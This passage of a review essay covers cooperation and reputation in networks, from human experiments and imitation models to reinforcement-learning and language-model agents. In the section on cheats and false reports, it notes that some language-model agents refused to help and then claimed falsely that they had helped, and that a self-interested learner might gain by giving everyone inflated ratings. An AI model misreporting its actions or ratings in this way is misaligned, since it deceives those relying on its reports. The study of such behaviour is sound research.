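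If C learns that B cheated A, C can avoid being cheated too, even if the prospect of C finding out did not deter B. Corten and colleagues cite a trust experiment by Buskens and others that found evidence that people use what they learn about others' past behaviour, but much less evidence that they behave better because others will learn about theirs. The theory of community enforcement depends on this deterrent effect.

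Gossip has had mixed effects on cooperation. In *Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016), people in a four-round public goods game could send notes about group members to those members' future partners. This option increased both cooperation and earnings. A punishment option, which let people pay to reduce someone else's earnings by three times the amount they paid, had no overall effect on cooperation and lowered earnings. In *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, reputations based on gossip didn't increase cooperation in the long run. Players met new partners at random and had no public information, and cooperation may have collapsed before reputations had time to develop.

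### More partners, weaker reciprocity

Guido, Derex and Romaniuc (2024), in *Network Connectivity and Repeated Interactions in an Information Sharing Dilemma*, studied whether people share discoveries with competitors. They placed 300 students in networks of 15 for 30 rounds. In each round, a player had a 40% chance of finding a bonus that would increase their later scores. A player who found one could keep it or share it with all their partners. Pay depended partly on players' final ranking, so sharing helped their rivals.

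Players had either two or four partners, who stayed the same throughout or changed at random every round. The table shows the average share of bonuses that players passed on.

| Partners | Same partners throughout | New partners each round | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 81% | 68% | 13 points (p < 0.01) |
| Four | 69% | 64% | 5 points (p = 0.30) |

The experiment tests bilateral enforcement, because players heard nothing about how their partners had treated others, although Guido and colleagues describe the effect of keeping the same partners as reputation. Enforcement was also harder for players with more partners, because players learned how many of their partners had found and shared a bonus, but not which ones. A player who noticed that someone had kept a bonus had four suspects instead of two and could respond only by withholding from all of them. Guido and colleagues suggest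 that people with many partners may also feel less accountable, but the design can't separate these explanations. The p-values in the table are probably too low, because they were calculated as if the 75 players in each condition were independent, when those players were in only five networks.

### Favour exchange in the laboratory

Players in these experiments couldn't end a relationship. *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* tested the favour-exchange theory of Jackson and colleagues with 225 students in Singapore, who could delete their links. Players earned 100 points for each link they still had at the end and 110 for each link they deleted. Deleting a link was therefore worthwhile if a player would lose only that link, but usually not if they would lose two. The computer called on players in random order to delete one of their links or keep them all. The game ended when everyone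 in turn had kept their links or no links were left.

Players saw the current network before each decision, so they didn't have to guess who was linked to whom. They played on 11 networks, six of which are renegotiation-proof under the theory. The odds that a player would delete a link were about 60% lower in these six than in the other five.

People in the experiment cooperated most in simple rings of three, four or five players. The results don't support the further prediction that social quilts, where a refusal does only local damage, would sustain cooperation best. Networks of two or three triangles sharing one player are quilts, but people cooperated less in them than in the other renegotiation-proof networks.

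*Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* attributes this to the number of steps players have to think ahead. In a ring, any deletion ends every link. In two triangles that share a player, one triangle survives a deletion, so players have to work out which links will last before they can tell what they would lose.

Practice changed which factors predicted students' choices. When they first played, the type of network had no significant effect, apart from weak signs that they cooperated more in triangles. Students who had kept all the money in a separate game about sharing with a stranger were more likely to delete links. The students then practised on all 11 networks against computer players that always made the best choice. When they played each other again, selfishness in the sharing game no longer predicted their decisions, but the network did. The odds of deleting a link were about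 82% lower in rings of four or five than in networks that are not renegotiation-proof, but they were not significantly lower in networks of two or three triangles.

Complexity may not be the only reason, because the shared player in these networks has four or six links, while nobody in a ring has more than two. But if people do cooperate more when the consequences are easy to see, they will be most reliable in networks like the ring, where one mistake does the most damage.

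### Choosing and dropping partners

When people can also form new links, they can replace a partner who cheats. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that cooperation stayed high when players could change their links frequently. Players tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators. Fixed networks and slowly changing ones didn't improve cooperation, according to Corten and colleagues' summary.

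*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013) varied how often players could change their links in 90 networks with 1,529 participants, and found high cooperation at an intermediate rate. When players could rarely change links, they kept many of them, including links to defectors. When they could change links very often, defectors reconnected to cooperators who were trying to get away from them, and cooperators began to defect as well. The insurance model rules out such reconnection by assuming that agents can't replace lost links.

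The changes also have to be deliberate. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let players move around a grid instead of choosing partners and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Groups of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, when those at the edges grew tired of being cheated.

In *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) studied how people choose between dropping a defector and defecting in return. They put 384 students into groups of 12 for at least 25 rounds. Each player chose one action for all partners and could see each partner's last five actions. In each round, either 9% or 50% of pairs had a chance to change their link. Either player could cut a link, but both had to agree to a new one. In half of the groups, the computer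 reversed each action with 15% probability, and others saw only the result.

The last column below is calculated from the average cooperation rate and number of partners.

| Pairs that could change | Chance of a reversed action | Share of all pairs linked and cooperating | Average partners | Share of linked pairs cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0 | 25.5% | 7.5 | 37% |
| 9% | 15% | 14.4% | 7.3 | 22% |
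| 50% | 0 | 28.5% | 6.2 | 51% |
| 50% | 15% | 19.8% | 6.7 | 32% |

Reversed actions significantly reduced cooperation at both rates of change. Faster change increased the share of all pairs that were linked and cooperating, but not significantly, so Gallo and colleagues didn't reproduce the strong effect Rand and colleagues had found. The difference in cooperation looks much larger when only linked pairs are counted, partly because players had fewer links when they could change them often. But Gallo and colleagues report the same results when they count cooperating players instead of pairs. Frequent changes may therefore have helped cooperators avoid defectors more than they turned defectors into cooperators.

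To some extent, people dropped partners instead of defecting against them. When no actions were reversed, a cooperator's odds of switching to defection were about ten times as high if half of their partners had defected in the previous round as if none had. When links changed quickly, the odds were only about six times as high. This makes sense, because cutting a link punishes only the defector.

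When the network changed quickly, players were more forgiving if they couldn't be sure that a defection was intended. If actions could be flipped to the opposite, the odds of cutting a link to someone who had cooperated at most once in five rounds were about 60% lower, and the odds of offering such a person a new link about doubled. Players who had cooperated in the first round also no longer linked mainly to each other. When the network changed slowly, these effects weren't significant, probably because a player who gave an intentional defector a second chance might be stuck with them for many rounds.

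Cooperators in this experiment lost nothing by cutting off a defector, because a link to a defector lost them points each round and an absent link gave zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would give up a partner who treats them well to punish that partner for cheating someone else.

Gallo and Yan (2015) separated the effects of knowing players' reputations and knowing the network in a similar game. As Gallo and colleagues summarise it, players needed to know everybody's reputation to achieve a high level of cooperation. Showing them the whole network as well didn't change the overall level, only how cooperation was distributed among the players. Someone choosing a partner needs to know how that person behaves, and may not care whom else they deal with. In the insurance model, by contrast, a cheat needs to know the network to work out which partners won't hear about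 the offence.

In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) found that selfishness spread even when players could change partners. They suspect this is because cooperators retaliate despite the cost to themselves. They also suggest that a player surrounded by defectors may still start cooperating to attract better partners.

*Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (Melamed, Simpson and Harrell, 2017) gives two possible explanations for these results. Selfish people might cooperate to keep profitable partners, or changing networks might increase cooperation only because some people care about others and find each other. If the second explanation is right, the results may not carry over to agents that pursue only their owners' interests.

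### Predictions that remain untested

The experiments differ in how closely their rules match the theory.

| Experiment | Separate choice for each partner | Players can cut links | What players see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | No | No | Each partner's contribution |
| Corten and colleagues | Yes | No | Own results or everyone's |
| Guido and colleagues | No | No | How many partners found and shared a bonus |
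| *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* | Yes | Yes, permanently | The current network |
| Gallo and colleagues | Only when changing links | Yes, and form new ones | Each partner's last five actions |

None of these five experiments varies how many links news can travel, so they don't test the central prediction of Bloch and colleagues that trees and complete graphs are stable while many networks with an intermediate number of links are not. An experiment could test this by comparing two four-player networks with four links each: a square, and a triangle with one player attached. Players would receive random incomes, share them with their partners and permanently lose any link they cheated on. If victims could warn only their direct partners, patient players should cheat in the square but not in the triangle network. If warnings could travel two links, they should stop cheating in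 the square as well.

The program would also have to let players see the whole network and what their partners gave to and received from others, as the model assumes. If it delivered the warnings automatically, the experiment would test only whether the punishment works. To test whether victims report truthfully, the program would have to let them stay silent and then meet another partner they could cheat. In the experiments by Corten and colleagues and by Gallo and colleagues, the computer displayed past behaviour, so players could not hide an offence or invent one.

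## Networks of agents that learn by imitation or reward

The people in these experiments could have worked out how refusing to help would hurt them later. Many software agents never do this. An owner may copy the settings of a more profitable agent nearby, or train an agent by trial and error to repeat whatever has earned rewards. Such agents can still end up helping each other, though often for different reasons and on different networks.

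### Copying successful neighbours

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) studies a population in which every agent either helps all its neighbours or helps none. As in the donation game, each favour lowers the giver's payoff by $c$ and raises the receiver's by $b$. The agents have no memory and no reputations.

At each step, one randomly chosen agent copies the strategy of one of its $k$ neighbours. An agent with payoff $P$ has a fitness of $1 - w + wP$, and a neighbour's chance of being copied is proportional to its fitness. Biologists call this death-birth updating, because in their version the agent dies and its neighbours' offspring compete for the empty place. Under weak selection, $w$ is close to 0, so payoffs only slightly influence whom agents copy. If $w$ is 0.01, a neighbour that earns one unit more than another is about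 1% more likely to be copied.

Suppose a single cooperator starts at a random position among $N - 1$ defectors. If payoffs made no difference, its strategy would eventually take over the whole population with probability $1/N$. Selection favours cooperation if the actual probability is higher. Under weak selection, and in a population much larger than $k$, this happens when

$$\frac{b}{c} > k.$$

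To see why, suppose a cooperator and a defector are both neighbours of the agent that is about to change. The cooperator loses $ck$ by doing favours for its neighbours, and the defector loses nothing. Strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour, so cooperators tend to be next to other cooperators. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that, not counting the agent about to change, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. Its net advantage is therefore $b - ck$. The difference is one neighbour however large $k$ is, so further links increase the cooperator's loss without increasing the benefit it gains over the defector.

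With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, this advantage is 1 in a ring, where $k = 2$, and −1 in a network where everyone has four neighbours. The formula doesn't cover the complete graph, because $k$ is almost as large as the population. In a complete graph, any defector receives at least as much help as any cooperator and gives none, so selection opposes cooperation whatever the ratio of benefit to cost.

| Network | Agent always copies a neighbour | Agent may keep its own strategy |
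|---|---|---|
| Ring, $k = 2$ | favours cooperation (needs $b/c > 2$) | opposes it (needs $b/c > 4$) |
| Four neighbours each, $k = 4$ | opposes it (needs $b/c > 4$) | opposes it (needs $b/c > 6$) |
| Complete graph | opposes it at any ratio | opposes it at any ratio |

The last column shows that the condition for cooperation depends heavily on the copying rule. If the agent compares its own fitness with its neighbours' before deciding, defectors are harder to convert because they earn more, and the condition becomes $b/c > k + 2$. Under a third process, agents with high fitness pass their strategy to a random neighbour. Selection then never favours cooperation, because a neighbouring cooperator and defector compete directly. The cooperator's extra cooperating neighbour no longer gives it an advantage, since the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour.

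Small networks are also an exception. In the square A–B–C–D, suppose A is about to copy B or D. Both have A and C as their only neighbours, so both receive the same help, and if only one cooperates, it earns less than the other. Selection therefore opposes cooperation in the square however large the benefit. For a ring of $N$ agents, the exact condition under weak selection is $b/c > 2(N-2)/(N-4)$, so a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 is enough only with nine or more agents.

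The derivation for larger values of $k$ is an approximation that ignores short cycles. In simulations with 100 and 500 agents, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the approximation worked well on five types of network, and better with 500 agents than with 100. It was less accurate where agents had many neighbours on average and some had far more than others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, find that a lone cooperator on such a network is more likely to take over if it has more neighbours. For networks whose links differ in strength, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, use an "effective degree", a count of an agent's neighbours that takes link strength into account.

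### Why these agents do better with few links

Repeated-game models such as Ali and Miller's can favour cliques because all of a defector's partners soon stop cooperating with it. Agents in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model can't respond this way because they don't know what anyone did before and can't refuse one neighbour while helping another. A defector in a clique therefore keeps receiving help from every cooperator until those cooperators happen to change their strategy. Cooperators can do well only when they are next to one another and away from defectors, which is easier when everyone has few links.

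Whether a square or a clique is a good choice therefore depends on what its agents can remember. In a dense network, giving simple agents a memory of past dealings might increase cooperation more than removing links would.

Ohtsuki and colleagues predicted that people who play a one-off game on a network would also cooperate more if they had fewer neighbours. Suri and Watts gave everyone five partners in all their networks, so their experiment couldn't reveal this effect. In the experiment by Rand, Nowak, Fowler and Christakis, a fixed network helped cooperation only when the benefits were large enough, which fits the rule better.

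### Placing fixed agents among imitators

An operator that can't change a network's links may still be able to add its own agents. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) calculate what happens when agents programmed with a fixed rule take up a random share $p$ of the positions in a network. The ordinary agents copy one another by death-birth updating but don't copy the programmed ones.

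The programmed agents are of two kinds. Neutral agents neither give nor receive anything. Reciprocating agents help cooperators and refuse defectors, so a cooperator earns $b - c$ from each of them and a defector earns nothing. The ordinary agents occasionally switch strategy at random, and the calculation gives the long-run share of cooperators among them. When $b/c$ is below $k$, this share exceeds one half only if

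$$p > \frac{(c/b)k - 1}{k - 1} \ \text{(reciprocating)}, \qquad p > \frac{(c/b)k - 1}{(c/b)(k - 1)} \ \text{(neutral)}.$$

In the case that failed above, with four neighbours and $b/c = 3$, reciprocating agents need to fill one ninth of the positions and neutral agents one third. Neutral agents help because they reduce the number of neighbours to whom cooperators give favours. Their condition is equivalent to $b/c > 1 + (k-1)(1-p)$, which is the original rule with $k$ replaced by a smaller number of neighbours.

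Adding more programmed agents eventually reduces cooperation. An ordinary agent can choose to copy a more successful neighbour over a less successful one only if it has at least two ordinary neighbours. If it has just one, it copies that neighbour regardless of the neighbour's payoff. When programmed agents fill most of the network, payoffs hardly influence which behaviour spreads, and the share of cooperators returns to one half. Programmed agents also separate cooperators from one another.

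Fu and colleagues simulated 800 positions with four neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio ($b/c$) of 3.5. Cooperation was highest when programmed agents held 40% to 50% of the positions. According to their formula, the long-run share of cooperators for these settings is about 42% without programmed agents. With the share of programmed agents that maximises cooperation, cooperators rise to about 56% if the programmed agents are neutral and 78% if they reciprocate. At $b/c = 3$, the formula gives that maximising share as about 45% for reciprocating agents and 59% for neutral ones.

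The formula assumes weak selection, rare random switching, random placement and the same number of links for every agent. It also becomes unreliable when programmed agents outnumber ordinary ones. A single operator that held nearly half of all positions would have great influence over the network, and the model assumes that this operator wants everyone to cooperate.

### Learning a reputation system from payoffs

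Agents trained by reinforcement learning try actions and adjust their policy, the rule that links what they observe to what they do, to get more reward. Reputation is hard to learn this way. An agent that refuses a favour gains immediately, while the loss comes later and from a different partner, so the agent has trouble learning that the refusal led to the loss.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called COOPER that learns how to judge others and how to treat them at the same time. In most of their experiments, ten agents play for 50 steps. The network carries only gossip, and the program pairs agents for games at random whether or not they have a link. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every agent, starting at 0. At each step, it does the following:

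1. It combines its own scores with those of its neighbours in the network.
2. It decides how to treat its partner, based on the partner's score and an estimate of its own reputation.
3. It updates the partner's score, based on what both of them did in their last two meetings.

The only reward is the payoff from the game. The agents are not told that a high score is good or that helping should earn one.

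The main game is the donation game with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3. In a second game, two agents of different colours collect coins on a small grid. An agent gains 1 for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Song and colleagues use complete graphs, small-world networks, which have mostly local links and a few shortcuts, and scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links.

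When all ten agents used COOPER, they cooperated 72.6% of the time in the donation game on scale-free networks. They cooperated less on small-world networks and least on complete graphs. COOPER did better than PPO, a standard learning method that doesn't treat reputation specially, and LR2, which scales an agent's rewards by its reputation. The improvement was moderate in the coin game. Cooperation fell when the agents couldn't gossip, and it didn't develop when they couldn't update scores from their own meetings.

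Song and colleagues relate the success of scale-free networks to earlier work in which hubs supported cooperation. According to *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, agents in that work played only with their neighbours, so hubs played more games than other agents. In COOPER, a hub's extra links only let it exchange gossip with more agents, so the earlier explanation may not apply.

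A single COOPER agent could also change the behaviour of others. Song and colleagues placed one among nine agents programmed to refuse to help anyone with a score of 0.5 or less. Without it, the nine would refuse each other forever. The COOPER agent kept helping until its score passed the threshold, and it gave good scores to those that helped in return. The others then began to help each other, especially if the COOPER agent was a hub.

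The rule that the agents learned on the complete graph is less reassuring, because two agents that start with scores of 0 alternate between helping and refusing each other. An agent helps partners with scores above −0.3 and refuses those with scores below −0.6. It lowers a partner's score by about 1 after helping and raises it by about 1 after refusing. The two agents earn an average payoff of 0.1 per meeting, half of what they would earn from constant cooperation.

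Song and colleagues call this policy a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone, but their example checks only a single refusal, which leaves the cheat's total payoff unchanged. Under the rule as they describe it, an agent alternates between cooperating and refusing, whatever its partner does. A partner that always refused would receive 0.5 in every second meeting and never lose anything, averaging 0.25 per meeting. This calculation leaves out gossip, which might expose the refuser, but it suggests that a high rate of cooperation in training doesn't guarantee that cheating is unprofitable.

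### One learner among fixed opponents

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one agent can learn to fit into a population that already has a reputation system. There is no network, and the other agents never learn. At each step of a donation game, the program picks a donor and a recipient. The donor sees the recipient's reputation and chooses how much to give, between nothing and the full amount. The recipient then rates the donor between 0 and 1, and the rating becomes part of the donor's public record.

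The learner has one policy for giving and another for rating, and its reward is its unmodified payoff. It records how the others act and rate, fits a mathematical model of each agent to these records, and then replays the meetings with the models in place of the real agents. Because the models are smooth functions, the learner can calculate how a slightly larger gift now would change its rating, how that rating would change the gifts it later receives, and what those gifts would add to its total payoff. This calculation is the "reciprocity gradient" of the title. Most other methods have to estimate the effect of a gift on total payoff from many noisy trials.

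In the hardest test, the learner faced one agent that never gives and one that gives more when its own and its partner's reputations are both high. The learner had to give to the second agent and rate it well. It reached 99% of Lin and colleagues' benchmark payoff for full cooperation. LR2 and the standard learning method TD3 ended up giving almost nothing to anyone. When the opponents used stern judging or simple standing in ways that made one constant response the best, all the methods did well.

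The other agents in these tests cooperate because they were programmed to. The results show that a self-interested learner can discover the benefits of a good reputation, but not that a population of such learners would create a reputation system.

### How far gossip reaches

*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) fixes the assessment rule and varies how far opinions spread. After observing others, each agent averages its opinions with those of all agents within a chosen distance. This distance can be zero, so that opinions stay private, or large enough to include everyone. An agent's reputation is the population's average opinion of it over recent observations. Its reward in each step is its payoff plus its reputation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

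The first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which 15 agents play in new random groups of five each round. Each agent sees its own reputation and its opinions of the others in its group. An agent that cooperates earns a good opinion, and one that defects earns a bad opinion from those who cooperated with it. With reputation and gossip, agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whether opinions travelled a short distance or reached everyone. Agents trained on payoffs alone, without reputation information, almost always defected.

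Most of this difference may come from the bonus for reputation. If everyone else cooperates, an agent earns 2 per round by cooperating and 3 by defecting. But a constant cooperator's reputation approaches 1 and a constant defector's approaches −1, so with the bonus the totals are about 3 and 2. Cooperating is therefore better even if nobody ever treats a defector differently. The comparison was with agents that had neither the bonus nor the information, so it can't separate the effects of the two. An owner interested only in profit would have no reason to add such a bonus to its agent's reward.

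The distance mattered more in the second game, Harvest, in which ten agents move around a grid and collect apples. Apples grow back more slowly where few remain, and not at all once an area is empty. Agents can temporarily remove each other from the game with a beam. They form a bad opinion of any agent that takes one of the last two apples in view, is nearby when no apples are left, or uses the beam on an agent in good standing. Agents share opinions only when they are close enough to each other, so the gossip network changes as they move.

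Agents without reputations collected about 50 apples each by the end of training, while those with reputations collected more than 110, even without gossip. Wider gossip raised the total further and made agents wait longer before harvesting. But when opinions reached everyone, the apples were less equally distributed. Wu and Silva suggest that when an agent had a bad reputation, all the others could then recognise it and repeatedly used the beam on it, leaving it little chance to recover. Gossip over a medium distance kept most of the benefits without this inequality.

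### New partners, false gossip and larger populations

The next table shows how far each paper tests its method under less favourable conditions.

| Paper | New partners | False gossip | Larger populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Random pairs, but each pair meets about five times | Cooperation falls from 72.6% to 47% | 39.8% with 30 agents, 33.6% with 60 |
| Lin and colleagues | Payoff falls from 99% to 79% of the benchmark if each pair meets only once in each role | Not tested | Little change in payoff from 5 to 30 agents |
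| Wu and Silva | Groups change every round, but within the same 15 agents | Not tested | Not tested |

Only Lin and colleagues test what happens when agents cannot meet again and repay each other directly. In that test, the learner still gave more to some partners than to others, but it rated everyone alike because its ratings now had much less effect on its own payoff. Agents that rarely meet twice may therefore still have reason to protect their own reputations but lose the incentive to provide useful information about others. All three papers also measure agents' performance in the same population the agents trained in. In an open market, an agent would meet partners trained elsewhere, which may interpret the same score differently.

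Song and colleagues' test of false gossip is preliminary. They suggest that agents could learn to trust a neighbour less when its reports don't match what they see later, but they leave this to future work. Even honest agents cooperated only 48% of the time when their scores for each other started at random values instead of 0, about as little as with false gossip. When all scores started at 1, they cooperated 38% of the time.

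Self-interested learners may also have a reason to send false ratings. In another test, Lin and colleagues consider opponents that give generously to agents with good reputations and rate others by how much they gave. The researchers predict that the learner does best by rating everyone highly, since agents with better reputations receive more and then treat the learner better in turn. If every agent did this, ratings would no longer distinguish cooperators from defectors. Wu and Silva, by contrast, assume agents report their opinions truthfully.

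Song and colleagues attribute the decline in cooperation in larger populations to slower gossip. The average distance between two agents rises from about 1.6 links with ten agents to about 3 with 60. But gossip is fastest on a complete graph, where they found the least cooperation, so speed can't be the whole explanation. They also gave all population sizes the same number of training steps, and the larger groups may have needed more. The learner in *The Reciprocity Gradient* avoids this difficulty because the other agents' behaviour stays the same while it learns, however many there are.

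## Experiments with language-model agents

The learners in the previous section needed long training to learn that refusing a favour could hurt them later. A language model can read the rules of a game in its prompt and, in principle, work out the consequences before its first move. Researchers can therefore test it much as they test people, by explaining a game and recording its choices.

Without an added incentive, recent models rarely cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to earn as many points as they could in four games, each played only once. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. All except GPT-4o, the oldest, almost always took the selfish action. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

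### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents, and tested them with the same models on the same four games:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
- In a public goods game for three, a player who gives up 1 point adds half a point to everyone's total, including its own.
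- In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and both receive the lower one. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

The mechanisms work as follows:

- **Repetition.** The same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
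- **Reputation.** Agents get new partners at random in every round and see each partner's recent games. In a fuller version they also see the recent games of the partner's earlier partners, and so on.
- **Mediation.** An agent can let a mediator choose for it. Everyone knows the mediator's rule in advance, and its choice depends on who else has delegated.
- **Contracts.** Agents can agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

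For mediation and contracts, each agent proposes a version and the agents vote on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of players three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved on average, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
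|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The last column shows the results of a simulation in which owners gradually switch, over 1,000 steps, to whichever models earn more. The models themselves don't change. Selection removes the few cooperators when there is no mechanism, but under repetition, mediation or contracts it removes the models that handle the mechanism badly. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't do this calculation for reputation, which has no fixed match-ups to take payoffs from, so only the first column allows a fair comparison of all the mechanisms.

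### Why the mechanisms differ in practice

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms permits an equilibrium in which selfish agents earn as much as they would if everyone cooperated, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue and that reputations include the fuller records. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on what they expect of each other, and to cooperate, agents must expect much more of each other under some mechanisms than under others.

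In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a contract might make a lone defector pay its partner 1.5 points. If the partner cooperates, an agent then gets 2 points by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the partner defects, it gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to predict its partner's choice.

Suppose a mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it, and defects for the delegating agent if only one does. An agent whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting on its own. If the partner doesn't delegate, the two choices give the same result, so delegating is never worse than defecting.

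When two agents interact repeatedly, cooperating benefits an agent only if its partner will cooperate in return and stop after a defection. With such a partner, a one-half probability of another round is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. When cooperation depends on reputation, an agent must expect strangers to read its record and treat it accordingly, even though it has never interacted with them.

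The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. When Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify it, uncertainty about other players appeared in 58% of cases under reputation, more than under any other mechanism. Agents faced the simplest decision under contracts, once they had accepted one. In most games, at least one proposed mediator or contract won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time, so the group needed only one member who could design a good one. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even after the vote, which helps to explain why mediation did worse than contracts before selection.

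Contracts can also divide the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. More importantly, contracts need someone to enforce the payments, and mediators need someone to carry out the delegated choices. Agents without an outside authority have to rely on repetition and reputation, the two mechanisms that worked less well in the mixed population.

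### When partners keep changing

Changing partners cut the gain from cooperation from 59% to 32% or less. Part of this drop began in the first round, when agents had no records to consult. In that round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, all the models except the two versions of Gemini took the selfish action 50% to 100% of the time, so many agents started with a bad record.

After that, agents gained little from a good record. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, as a reputation system requires. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. This may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation, since agents lack a history only at the start. Still, an agent has little reason to protect its record if cooperating doesn't earn it better treatment.

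There is no sign that the fuller records helped, although they should have made it easier for agents to distinguish a justified refusal from cheating, as simple standing and stern judging do. The average fell from 32% to 23%, but the margins of error are 14 and 10 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance.

In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, shorter records increased cooperation under reputation, perhaps because the models handle long histories poorly. A lower chance of another round also increased it, contrary to the theory's prediction. Under repetition, the chance of another round made no difference, which is consistent with the theory because all the values tested, from 0.7 to 0.9, were above the threshold of one half.

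### Gossip that passes judgement

A list of past actions doesn't tell an agent how others will judge its next action. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets agents express their judgements in words. In its framework, ALIGN, agents play a donation game in which no two meet twice, so nobody can return a favour directly. After each meeting, the recipient sends everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Before acting, a donor reads all earlier messages, its own history and its notes on what it has learned. Its only stated goal is to maximise its own payoff.

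Zhu and colleagues tested eight models. All the agents in a game used the same model, and each game ran five times. The table shows how often the agents cooperated in games with no fixed end.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
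| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

The three lowest figures with gossip have standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points, so their ranking is unreliable. Gossip still increased cooperation for every model. It also increased total payoffs in an investment game and in a simulated market where sellers choose the quality of their products.

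When the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even when agents could gossip, as backward reasoning from the last round predicts. Some chat models kept cooperating even though they no longer benefited from it. In the game without a fixed end, cooperation generally increased with the discount factor, especially among reasoning models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning leads models to cooperate when they can gain from it, rather than making them selfish in every situation. These results support the theory better than a high rate of cooperation alone would, because the same models stopped cooperating when the incentive disappeared.

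An early study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) examined cultural evolution among language-model agents, in which later agents inherit the strategies of successful earlier ones. According to Zhu and colleagues, its agents had central access to records of each other's dealings and played games of fixed length, in which selfish agents have no reason to cooperate. ALIGN replaces the central record with the recipients' own messages and removes the fixed end. The selection step in *CoopEval* shows that competition between models can favour cooperation, at least when games are repeated or agents can use mediators or contracts.

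### Cheats and false reports

Zhu and colleagues also added a greedy agent that never helped and never sent messages. Agents using reasoning models criticised it after 92.2% of their encounters with it. Other agents then helped it much less often than they helped each other, and the group continued to cooperate.

Some agents praised donors that had refused or criticised donors that had helped, but cooperation remained high. In another test, donors could also report on their own actions. Agents using DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning always helped and told the truth, while those using o4-mini helped 94% of the time and were honest 97% of the time. Some agents using Qwen3-235B or Llama 4 Maverick refused and then claimed to have helped, which reduced their own payoffs. The greedy agent stayed silent, however, so its exclusion doesn't show how the group would deal with a cheat that falsely accuses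 others.

In ALIGN, cooperation fell sharply for most models when agents could gossip only by sending a 0 or a 1 with no agreed meaning, even though all the agents in a game were copies of one model. Telling them that 1 was positive helped, but several models still did worse than with verbal gossip. The use of words may be one reason why gossip worked so much better in ALIGN than records of actions did in *CoopEval*. Another possible reason is that *CoopEval* mixed different models, some of which defected from the start.

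The prompts in ALIGN's main experiments also helped the agents by describing backward induction and another standard method for checking whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Without these descriptions, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning still cooperated fully, but Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2 cooperated less. Every message reached all agents at once, so ALIGN tests whether agents act on news, not whether news reaches the right agents through a network.

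### Reputations that reshape the network

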